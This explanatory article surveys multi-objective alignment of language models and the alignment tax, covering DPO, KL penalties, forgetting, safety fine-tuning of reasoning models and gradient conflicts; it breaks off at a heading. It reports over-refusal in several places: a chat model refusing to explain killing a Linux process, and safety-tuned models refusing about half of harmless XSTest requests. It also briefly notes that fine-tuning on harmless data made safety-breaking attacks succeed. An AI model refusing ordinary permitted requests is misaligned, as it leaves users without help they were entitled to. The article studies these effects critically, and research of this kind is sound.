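# Keeping a Language Model's General Ability While Aligning It to Several Objectives at Once

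## Background: what is to be kept and what is to be changed

A large language model is a program that continues text. It acquires most of its abilities (facts, arithmetic, programming, several human languages) by learning to predict vast amounts of text. Its developers then adjust it to behave as they want, a process called alignment. Alignment usually has multiple, partly conflicting aims, and it can unintentionally damage the model's existing abilities. Researchers in multi-objective alignment look for ways to serve several aims at once, and some also try to preserve those abilities.

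Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back. A good answer depends on knowing that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding. It also has to meet some standard of conduct. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) proposed that an aligned assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear and concise attempt to answer the question. An honest one gives accurate information with the right degree of confidence, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time. A harmless one avoids offence, refuses to assist in dangerous acts and takes care with advice that has serious consequences. Askell, Bai and colleagues expected the best behaviour to be a compromise between these three objectives. For example, only telling the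 patient to ask a doctor is harmless but not very helpful. A warm, careful, fluent answer from a model that has lost its knowledge of pharmacology is worse, because the patient can't tell that the knowledge is missing.

### How a model writes, and how developers tune it

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary (65,536 tokens in the models of Askell and colleagues). A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

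p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If only three tokens could follow "Taking ibuprofen with warfarin is", and their logits were 3 for "risky", 2 for "usually" and 0 for "fine", their probabilities would be 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Adding 1 to the logit of "usually" would change the probabilities to 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024. In decoding, software then picks one token from the distribution and appends it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small changes at every step can compound into a large one over a paragraph.

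Pretraining sets the weights, the billions of adjustable numbers from which the model computes its logits. It goes through an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the weights to make each actual next token more probable. The result is a model that continues documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on tuning language models, gives the example of a purely pretrained model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and may well continue with the same question about Germany and Italy instead of answering, even though the answer is in its weights.

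Instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format. It uses the same next-token training as pretraining, but on examples that pair a request with a good reply. The loss is usually computed only on the reply's tokens, so the model learns to answer requests rather than predict them. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used roughly ten thousand examples, according to Lambert, and the open recipe Tülu 3 (2024) used about a million.

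Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes further and tries to make the model give answers that people prefer. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, typically a copy of the instruction-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Under this assumption, people choose an answer that scores one point higher than the other about 73% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts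 the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The trouble is that a reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, and hard optimisation exploits its errors. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and ends in a badly wrong answer. This is reward over-optimisation: the score goes on rising after true quality has stopped. Developers restrain it by charging the model for moving away from its starting point:

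maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this formula, π is the model being trained and π_ref is the reference model, a saved copy of the model that training started from. The KL divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)), measures in nats how far the distribution P has moved from Q, and is zero when the two are identical. In the three-token example above, raising one logit by 1 gives a KL divergence of about 0.12 nats. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. The penalty is largest where the tuned model assigns substantial probability to text that the reference model makes very unlikely.

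The penalty gives general ability only limited protection. The reference model is usually the instruction-tuned model, as Lambert notes, so the penalty cannot restore abilities already lost during instruction tuning. Developers also compute the penalty on answers to the prompts in their alignment data, so it measures how far the model moves on chemistry problems or Finnish text only if the data includes such prompts.

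Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023, optimises the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains directly on pairs of answers, increasing the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. The quantity β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) serves as the reward. The derivation relies on an exact formula for the best possible model under the KL penalty, which several decoding-time methods also use. DPO is much simpler to run than reinforcement learning, though Lambert judges its results slightly worse. Training often lowers the probability of the preferred answer as well as the rejected one, though by less, and some researchers suspect that the lost probability shifts to text that the preference data never covered.

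### Several objectives and the Pareto front

All of this assumes one reward. With several objectives, the usual approach is to train one reward model for each and add up their scores, as *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) sets out:

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y)

The preference weights w₁ to w_K set how much each objective counts. They are non-negative and sum to one, and a user or an operator may want to choose new ones for each use. The table applies them to five possible answers to the question about warfarin. The scores are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the first weight in each pair is for helpfulness.

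| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum at 0.9 / 0.1 | Sum at 0.5 / 0.5 | Sum at 0.1 / 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: explains the risk, recommends paracetamol, gives a daily dose | 9 | 4 | **8.5** | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| B: as A, but with a caution about the dose | 8 | 5 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| C: explains the risk, names paracetamol, leaves the dose to a pharmacist | 7 | 8 | 7.1 | **7.5** | 7.9 |
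| D: warns against ibuprofen, with no reason and no alternative | 5 | 6 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| E: declines and refers the patient to a doctor | 2 | 9 | 2.7 | 5.5 | **8.3** |

Answer C beats answer D on both objectives, so there is never a reason to give D. The other four answers form the Pareto front, where gaining on one objective always means losing on the other. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) aims its training algorithm at points with essentially this property. Changing the weights moves the choice along the front, from A through C to E. Trained models shift in the same way. In *Beyond Compromise* (2026), answers became more detailed and informative as the weight on helpfulness rose.

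*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out that anything that maximises a weighted sum with all weights positive must lie on the front, since improving one objective without worsening another would raise the sum. If a weight is zero, the maximum may lie off the front, because it might still be possible to improve the ignored objective without worsening the others. Not every point on the front maximises a weighted sum. Answer B, for example, is on the front, but A or C has a higher sum whatever the weights.

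A more basic doubt is whether the scores should be added at all. Helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from different sets of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model does not specify how many points of one are worth a point of the other. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the two as having "no natural scalarization", meaning no obvious way to combine them into one number. It instead maximises one objective subject to a minimum on each of the others. In the table, the most helpful answer with a harmlessness of at least 5 is B.

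### General ability and the alignment tax

General ability means performance on tasks that the alignment objectives do not target, such as knowledge, mathematics, coding and reading. Usually no reward model measures it. The alignment tax is the general ability that a model loses through alignment.

The phrase "alignment tax" is older than its use for measured losses in language models. The earliest example in Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* is a 2019 talk by alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant everything given up by insisting on alignment, and LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* still includes extra developer time and computing power along with lost performance. Askell and colleagues narrowed the term in 2021 to the worry that aligned models "may be weaker than raw or unaligned models". They tested models with and without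 a long prompt of example conversations, and found that the prompt made small models worse at coding but did not harm large ones. They added that stronger interventions might well do more harm.

In practice, researchers measure the alignment tax as the difference between benchmark scores before and after alignment. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, objects that this measures the tax without defining it, and offers a definition. It assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in the model's internal representations. The tax rate is the squared share of the safety direction that lies within the space of capability directions. If the rate is zero, safety can improve without reducing capability. A high rate means that the two are entangled, but squaring removes the sign, so the rate alone does not show whether a gain in safety would lower a given capability or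 raise it. The difference in scores is a crude measure, but it does show whether a capability fell or rose, and most of the evidence takes this form.

When people speak of preserving a model's generalisation, they mean more than its benchmark scores. Scores can hold steady while calibration gets worse. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.7 and now gives it 0.99 gets the same mark in a multiple-choice exam, though it may have become badly overconfident. Young cites work from 2025 that extends the idea of the tax to this loss of calibration. Diversity can also shrink without changing the scores. If the model used to produce ten different plans for a treatment schedule and now produces one plan in ten wordings, a test that grades a single answer won't detect the loss.

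Generalisation can also mean behaviour on inputs unlike the alignment data. Lambert recalls an early chat model that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program, on the ground that it could not help to harm living beings. A multiple-choice benchmark of Linux knowledge could easily have failed to reveal the problem. Lambert attributes such refusals partly to training and partly to the instructions that operators place before the conversation. A claim that a method "preserves generalisation" may be true in one of these senses and false in another. The medical question needs all of them: the fact, a fair statement of how certain that fact is, and a sensible response when the patient mentions a drug that no annotator saw.

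### Which model is the "base model"?

The alignment tax is measured against a starting model, but papers use the term "base model" differently. Lambert uses it for a pretrained model before any instruction tuning. Many papers on steering use it for a starting model that has already been instruction-tuned, and often trained with RLHF as well.

The choice of base model can determine whether alignment appears to have raised or lowered general ability. If a purely pretrained model scores 60 on an exam, its instruction-tuned version 66, and the version after further alignment 63, then alignment has raised the score by 3 points relative to the pretrained model but lowered it by 3 relative to the instruction-tuned one. Gains over the pretrained model are common because tuning draws out abilities that it has but seldom shows. Lambert cites OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average on popular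 benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed little apart from the stages after pretraining. It is therefore most useful to define the "base model" as the model whose general ability is worth keeping, and to state whether it is purely pretrained or already instruction-tuned. It is often the same as the reference model, but a developer may start DPO from an instruction-tuned model and still care about what the pretrained one could do.

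### Changing the weights or changing the decoding

One way to serve several objectives is to change the model's weights. The simplest method is a full run of RLHF or DPO on the weighted sum of the objectives, repeated for every new setting of the preference weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* describes methods that need less training. They train once per objective and then combine the results, for instance by averaging the parameters of the specialised models. Either way, a new model answers the patient, and its knowledge of pharmacology has to be tested again.

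The other way is to change the decoding and leave the base model frozen. A decoding-time method either adjusts the logits before each token or has the model write several answers and selects among them. Changing the preference weights then requires no new training, and turning the method off restores the original model. While the method is on, though, the patient reads text from an altered distribution, so the answer may leave out the fact about bleeding even though the model's parameters are unchanged.

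## How fine-tuning wears away general ability

The same weights in a language model contribute to pharmacology, French and long division, so a change that makes the model more careful with medical questions can also alter how it translates. For each batch of examples, fine-tuning software calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Alignment batches consist of requests for advice, insults, dangerous questions and the like. If they contain no chemistry, a step that makes the model worse at chemistry doesn't raise the loss, and nothing directs later steps to repair the damage. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have known about it since the late 1980s, when they saw it in small neural networks.

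A model with two adjustable numbers, w and b, can show the effect. It refuses a request with probability σ(w·d + b), where d is 1 for a dangerous request and 0 for a safe one. At the start w = 0 and b = −3, so it refuses about 5% of all requests. Developers then train it on dangerous requests alone until it refuses 95% of them, which requires w + b = 3. On a dangerous request, w and b have the same effect on the output, so training raises both by 3. That leaves b at 0, and the model now refuses half of all safe requests, although no safe request appeared in training. Raising w to 6 and leaving b at −3 would have achieved the same loss while still refusing only about 5% of safe requests. Training the model to answer a few safe requests as well would have given this second solution the lower loss.

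OpenAI ran into this problem in a full-scale model, InstructGPT, its early instruction-following version of GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that RLHF left the model worse than the pretrained GPT-3 at answering questions about a passage (the SQuAD and DROP benchmarks), choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. They mixed some of the original pretraining into RLHF by adding a term γ · E[log π(x)] to the objective, where x is pretraining text and γ sets the term's weight. This greatly reduced the regressions without lowering human labellers' ratings of the answers, and they found it more effective than raising the KL coefficient β. That makes sense, because the KL penalty applies only to the alignment prompts, and pretraining text covers subjects those prompts leave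 out.

### Erased or suppressed

If a tuned model's answer about ibuprofen doesn't mention the risk of bleeding, fine-tuning may have erased that fact from the weights or only suppressed it. In the second case, the weights still hold the fact, but the model now opens every medical answer with a referral to a doctor and never states it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that a single accuracy score cannot distinguish the two cases. To tell them apart, a tester can try a different prompt or retrain the model briefly on a few old examples. If twenty examples bring back thousands of correct answers, the knowledge must already have been in the weights, because twenty examples could not have supplied it.

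*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that many drops in performance are recoverable. In controlled experiments on synthetic data, the first few training steps on a new task disrupted what the paper calls task alignment, roughly how readily the model applies what it knows to a given type of request. Freezing the layers nearest the input substantially reduced the drop in performance. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) draws on a related idea from 2024, that a tuned model misidentifies its task and a well-chosen prompt can correct the error.

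Whether an ability was suppressed or erased matters more to the developer than to the patient, who gets a poor answer either way. The developer can easily recover a suppressed ability but has to teach the model an erased one again. Few studies of the alignment tax run the extra tests needed to tell the two apart, so their figures usually combine both kinds of loss.

An average score can also hide losses that are offset by gains. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly both before and after tuning, it may have kept the same 60, or lost 15 and gained 15 others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) therefore counts losses and gains separately, question by question. Models that had only been pretrained improved moderately to strongly at mathematics and logic after instruction tuning or reasoning training, with low to moderate forgetting overall.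 Further training of models that were already instruction-tuned had little effect with small datasets and mixed effects with large ones.

### Safety training on reasoning models

Some of the largest measured losses are in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers often make these models by training an instruction-tuned model to reason and then training it to be safe. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the safety training on three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, all built from the same instruction-tuned Qwen model. They updated all the weights using supervised fine-tuning (next-token training on example answers), with five passes over about a thousand safety examples.

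They compared two safety datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of "thinking" and a refusal. SafeChain contains long chains of thought written by another reasoning model. The table gives accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

| Reasoning model | GPQA: before | after DirectRefusal | after SafeChain | Harmful answers: before | after DirectRefusal | after SafeChain |
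|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 | 34.8 | 41.4 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

DirectRefusal made all three models much safer and much worse at science. For s1.1-32B, Huang and colleagues added two mathematics tests, and the average over all three tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5 with DirectRefusal and to 56.3 with SafeChain. The Qwen model had scored 40.8 before any reasoning training, so DirectRefusal lowered the average by more than that training had raised it. SafeChain reduced accuracy less but also improved safety less. On LIMO-32B, it lowered accuracy by eight points and made harmful answers slightly more common.

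The DeepSeek model lost only one point with SafeChain. Huang and colleagues noted that a larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, and guessed that training does less harm when the examples resemble what the model would have written itself. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, built a method on this guess. Before training, they ask the model to restate the reasoning and answer in each safety example in its own words. If a rewrite runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the instructions instead of following them, they use the original text. Training then proceeds as usual. These are their results for s1.1-7B, a smaller reasoning model, averaged over four reasoning benchmarks and three safety benchmarks.

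| Safety data | Reasoning: original examples | Reasoning: rewritten examples | Safety: original examples | Safety: rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.8 | – | 38.3 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting the safety examples recovered most of the loss with DirectRefusal but little of it with STAR-1. To test the explanation, Xie and colleagues compared the tuned models' solutions to mathematics problems with those of the starting model. As the number of original safety examples grew, the solutions became less similar and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When the total was held at 600 examples and the share of rewritten ones grew, both similarity and accuracy recovered. This is a correlation, and rewriting changes several things at once. DirectRefusal, for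 example, trains the model on very short thinking, and if that habit carried over to mathematics, accuracy could fall even if the model had forgotten no mathematics. Some of the lost reasoning ability may therefore have been suppressed rather than erased. Neither study tested whether a prompt could restore it.

Safety behaviour seems to have already been in the model's weights before fine-tuning. Ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the average safety score from 38.3 to 89.3, and ten from STAR-1 raised it to 98.2. As the two-number model predicts, the training also made the model refuse harmless requests. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous, the starting model refused none of the harmless ones, but after training on all of DirectRefusal it answered only about half. R1-ACT includes reasoning that concludes a request is not harmful, and after training on the full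 set the model still answered 81% of the harmless requests. After training on ten R1-ACT examples, all with harmful requests, it answered 44%.

The loss of reasoning disappeared in one further experiment, in which Xie and colleagues used the rewritten DirectRefusal data to train a small add-on to a compressed model (a technique called LoRA) instead of changing all the weights. Safety rose from 38.3 to 98.7 and reasoning from 57.8 to 59.2. The same procedure with the original examples left both scores almost unchanged, so the model had apparently learned nothing from them under those settings. One run on one small model proves little about larger ones, but it shows that a large gain in safety is possible without any loss of reasoning.

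### One model, three tasks

How much a model loses also depends on what it is asked to do afterwards. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, studied this in Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on questions about company filings. This fine-tuned model was both the reference model and the baseline. Yuan then trained it with a form of DPO on 549 pairs of answers. In 378 pairs, the preferred answer was long and detailed, and the rejected answer was a shortened version without its figures and dates. In the other 171, the preferred answer called the right software tool, and the rejected answer called a wrong one.

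The method was length-normalised DPO with a retention term. Ordinary DPO compares the total log-probabilities of the two answers, which depend heavily on their lengths. Length normalisation uses the average per token instead:

ℓ(y|x) = (1/|y|) Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

m = β[(ℓ(y_w|x) − ℓ_ref(y_w|x)) − (ℓ(y_l|x) − ℓ_ref(y_l|x))]

loss = −log σ(m) − 0.5 · ℓ(y_w|x)

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, |y| the number of tokens in an answer, and β is 0.5. The margin m measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than the reference model does. The last part of the loss, the retention term, rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer probable, which plain DPO does not guarantee. The term worked as intended, and the probability of the preferred answers hardly changed. At least 96% of the margin came from making the rejected ones less probable. By the end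 the margin was about 7, which means the typical probability of a token in a rejected answer had fallen by a factor of about 1.2 million.

Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds and tested the model on three tasks with 160 items each. In the extraction task, the model must copy a company's ticker symbol, a section number and a filing date from a passage into a fixed format. In the JSON task, it must write a correctly structured tool call. In the routing task, it must classify the user's question with one of five labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE.

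| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change | 90% interval across seeds | 90% interval across items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 |
| JSON calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 |

Yuan used an equivalence test to decide whether an ability had survived. The test assumes that the ability changed by at least some limit, here 5 points in either direction, and looks for evidence against that assumption. The ability counts as preserved only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies wholly between −5 and +5 points. A noisy study therefore fails, because its interval is too wide. The usual significance test assumes no change, so a small or noisy study often finds "no significant difference", which readers may take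 to mean that the ability is intact. Yuan fixed the limit before running six of the eight seeds, and required both intervals to lie within it and at least seven seeds to change by no more than 5 points.

Extraction passed. The JSON task narrowly failed, because the interval across items reached −5.31. Five items accounted for 28 of the 45 losses, so the result depends a good deal on which items were in the test. In most of the errors, the model called the right tool with the wrong ticker symbol. Routing failed with every seed, and final accuracy ranged from 49% to 77%.

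Partway through training, when the margin was about 3, extraction accuracy appeared to collapse to 61.6% under a scorer that required an exact match. The model was finding the right section but writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", and a scorer that treated the two as equal gave 98.8%. The knowledge was intact, but a program that accepted only "Item 1" would have rejected more than a third of the answers, so the right figure depends on the use. The decline in routing was not a scoring artefact of this kind. Some failures were invented labels, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, which peaked at 19.6% of outputs before falling to 10.6%. Valid but wrong labels kept increasing and made up 25.8% of outputs at the end.

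Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because its output, a bare label, is least like the long answers that dominated the preference data. This explanation is plausible but is based on only three tasks. Extraction had no preference pairs of its own either, yet the model kept that ability. This may be partly because at least half of the extraction items shared a company and section with filings used to make the preference pairs. Yuan also ran no version without the retention term, so the study can't show what that term prevented.

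### Does distance from the starting model predict the loss?

The number of trained weights is a poor guide to the damage, since Yuan trained an add-on with only 0.034% as many parameters as the model and routing still lost 30 points. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a better guide. They trained an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. They tested the resulting models on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and programming. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had lost almost nothing on these benchmarks, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning had lost a good deal.

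What predicted the loss, whichever method they used, was how far the model had moved on the new task:

E_x∼τ [KL(π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))]

Here τ is the set of prompts for the new task, π₀ is the model before training, and π is the model after it. Developers can compute this during training without testing any of the old abilities, which are too many to list.

The clearest evidence comes from a toy task. A small network looks at a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Forgetting is the accuracy it loses on a task it learned earlier, recognising items of clothing. A quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%, and changes in the network's internal activations at most 55%. For the language models, the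 relation was weaker but still strong, with the same kind of fit explaining 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to measurement noise.

The toy task also shows why reinforcement learning might change a model less. Suppose that, on seeing a 4, the network gives the label "4" a probability of 0.4, "8" a probability of 0.1, and the odd digits 0.5 between them. Reinforcement learning samples from these probabilities and reinforces the correct labels, which here are the even digits. If it removes the odd digits and keeps the proportions of the rest, it ends at 0.8 for "4" and 0.2 for "8". Supervised fine-tuning on labels that call every even digit "8" ends at 1.0 for "8". Both networks are now always right, but their KL divergences from the original network, KL(π ‖ π₀), are 0.69 and 2.30 nats. In general, the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL divergence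 from the original is the original restricted to its correct answers and rescaled, and that divergence is −log p(correct). Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning converges to the closest correct solution the model can represent.

If forgetting depends on how far training moves the network, supervised fine-tuning on well-chosen labels should cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning. In the toy task, fine-tuning on labels calculated to move the network least caused even less.

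Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters but explained the results differently. They trained each model to follow instructions, answer knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, then measured how far its average score fell on the other tasks, which included two safety tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers lowered this average by 27.8, 38.5 and 36.4 points after training on instructions, knowledge and arithmetic, respectively. Reinforcement learning lowered it by 3.4 points after training on instructions and raised it very slightly after training on the other two. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm learned less but also forgot little. Chen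 and colleagues concluded that the protection against forgetting comes from on-policy data, meaning answers the model itself writes during training.

Both studies find that on-policy training causes less forgetting, and neither attributes this to an explicit KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues also rule out learning from wrong answers as the cause, since reinforcing only correct answers worked about as well. The studies differ on why on-policy data help. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that such data are one way to keep the model close to its starting point, and that this closeness protects old abilities. Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.52) between KL divergence and forgetting, which means a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation. One Qwen model lost 14.0 points after supervised fine-tuning on knowledge questions, with a KL divergence of 3.0, but only 0.9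 points after reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles, with a KL divergence of 34.9. Differences between the tasks may account for some of this, but higher KL divergence could also accompany less forgetting within a single task.

In another experiment that bears on the disagreement, they had each model answer the training questions before training, kept its correct answers, and fine-tuned it on those. By the argument above, these answers come from the always-correct distribution closest to the model, so the method should cause little forgetting. Yet after learning knowledge questions this way, the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points, against 0.3 with reinforcement learning, and its KL divergence was 39.3, against 4.1. The model moved far and forgot, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict, but training on data close to the model did not keep it close. Generating new answers at the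 start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting. The most likely reading is that distance is a useful warning sign and that fresh on-policy data is a good way to limit that distance. Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain why a large shift on a new task should damage old abilities.

Both studies based their rewards on whether an answer was correct, not on a reward model, which alignment usually depends on. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning was also on-policy and had a KL penalty, but it still produced the regressions on reading and translation. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting once the target was far enough from the starting point.

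### When the tax is small or negative

Preference tuning often leaves benchmark scores unchanged or raises them. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) compared eleven preference-tuning methods on the same data. They started with the pretrained-only versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B and tuned them on example conversations before applying each method. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks, with results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, shown separately.

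| Training | Llama: average | Llama: GSM8K | Qwen: average | Qwen: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | 62.20 | 49.20 | 72.59 | 82.18 |
| then DPO | 65.67 | 54.97 | 74.06 | 84.46 |
| then R-DPO | 60.49 | 39.58 | 73.13 | 84.23 |
| then ORPO | 60.82 | 44.35 | 69.73 | 67.48 |

Ordinary DPO raised both models' averages across the six benchmarks. One of these, TruthfulQA, is close to an alignment objective because it tests truthfulness, but the Llama model's average still rises by 2.6 points without it. R-DPO, a variant that discourages long answers, lowered the Llama model's GSM8K score by almost ten points and raised the Qwen model's by two. ORPO, another variant, lowered both models' scores. Since the preference data were the same throughout, the differences must come from the method and the model.

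The training data also affect how much general ability a model loses, as the rewritten safety examples showed. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) links the loss to features of preference pairs, including the difference in length between the two answers. The stage of training at which developers align the model matters too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds text about the behaviour of AI systems to the pretraining data and reports an average drop of 2 to 4 points, with knowledge and instruction following largely unaffected and lower scores on some reasoning tests.

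A model can improve on standard benchmarks and still get worse at other tasks. Qu and colleagues also tested publicly released Llama 3 8B models, tuned with eight preference methods, on Arena-Hard, a collection of difficult user requests, with GPT-4.1 judging the answers. The version trained only on example conversations scored 26.4%. All eight preference-tuned versions scored lower, and the DPO version scored 16.3%.

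## Why several objectives compete with each other and with general ability

Training a model longer for harmlessness moves it further in much the same direction. Adding helpfulness requires movement in a second direction, and the KL penalty limits how far the model can move in total. Suppose the model can move a distance of 1, and each objective improves by the distance moved in its direction. A single objective can then gain 1. Two objectives with perpendicular directions don't conflict, but if they share the movement equally, each gains only 0.707, because √(0.707² + 0.707²) = 1. Four mutually perpendicular objectives gain 0.5 each. Two objectives whose directions are 120° apart also gain only 0.5 each, because the best compromise is 60° from both and cos 60° = 0.5.

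### When gradients oppose each other

Each objective has its own gradient, the direction of weight change that improves that objective fastest. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If the cosine is negative, the gradients conflict, and a small step along one makes the other objective worse.

Adding gradients can harm one objective even when another step would improve every objective. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients for improving helpfulness and harmlessness are (4, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). If each gets half the weight, their sum is (1.7, 0.4). A small step in that direction changes harmlessness in proportion to −0.6 × 1.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = −0.70, so harmlessness gets worse. A small step along (1, 2) would improve both objectives. The problem comes partly from the angle between the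 gradients and partly from their lengths, since the helpfulness gradient is four times as long. If they were equally long, their sum would improve both objectives. Gradient lengths can differ this much when reward models score on different scales.

Sometimes the conflict is already in the preference data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, trained models to write summaries that were both good and short. In 60% of their 92,858 pairs, annotators had preferred the longer summary. For such a pair, the weighted DPO loss is

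−w₁ log σ(m) − w₂ log σ(−m)

where m is the margin in favour of the better summary, w₁ is the weight on quality and w₂ the weight on conciseness. The loss is lowest when σ(m) = w₁. With equal weights, this means a margin of zero, so the model learns nothing from the pair. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the margin settles at log 4, about 1.39, whereas training for quality alone would keep increasing it. At those weights, training Llama 3.1 8B on the weighted sum improved quality but not conciseness. Chen, Li and colleagues improved both by tilting each step towards the objective that would otherwise gain least, and they used the preference weights to limit the tilt.

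Gradients that agree early in training may conflict later. Early on, the model may have plenty of room to improve on both objectives. On the Pareto front, no small step improves both, so their gradients must point in exactly opposite directions unless one of them is zero. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients while training an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 4 billion parameters for helpfulness and harmlessness. It averaged 0.66 over the first third of training, 0.58 over the second and 0.27 over the last. Conflicts appeared only in the last third, in 19% of updates.

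That run used Fang and colleagues' own method, which evens out the lengths of the gradients and removes the opposing parts when they conflict. When they just added the gradients, they recorded no conflicts, but the model scored lower on both helpfulness (5.19 against 5.59) and harmlessness (6.70 against 6.90). The most likely explanation is that simple addition left the model further from the front. Evening out the lengths mattered more than resolving conflicts. Leaving it out lowered helpfulness by 0.38 and harmlessness by 0.19, while leaving out conflict resolution lowered them by only 0.03 and 0.05. These runs had no KL penalty and used reward models for both training and evaluation, so over-optimisation may account for some of the gains.

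The gradients for alignment can also conflict with those for other tasks. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that the gradients for a user's task and for alignment stayed opposed when a quarter of the task data was harmful. One remedy is to project the conflicting part out of a gradient, as *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does to protect chosen abilities during safety training. But models can lose what they have learned even when there is little conflict. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples. In one setting, attacks then succeeded 83% of the time when the examples were chosen at random, and 54% when they were chosen to conflict least with safety.

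### Objectives and abilities as directions

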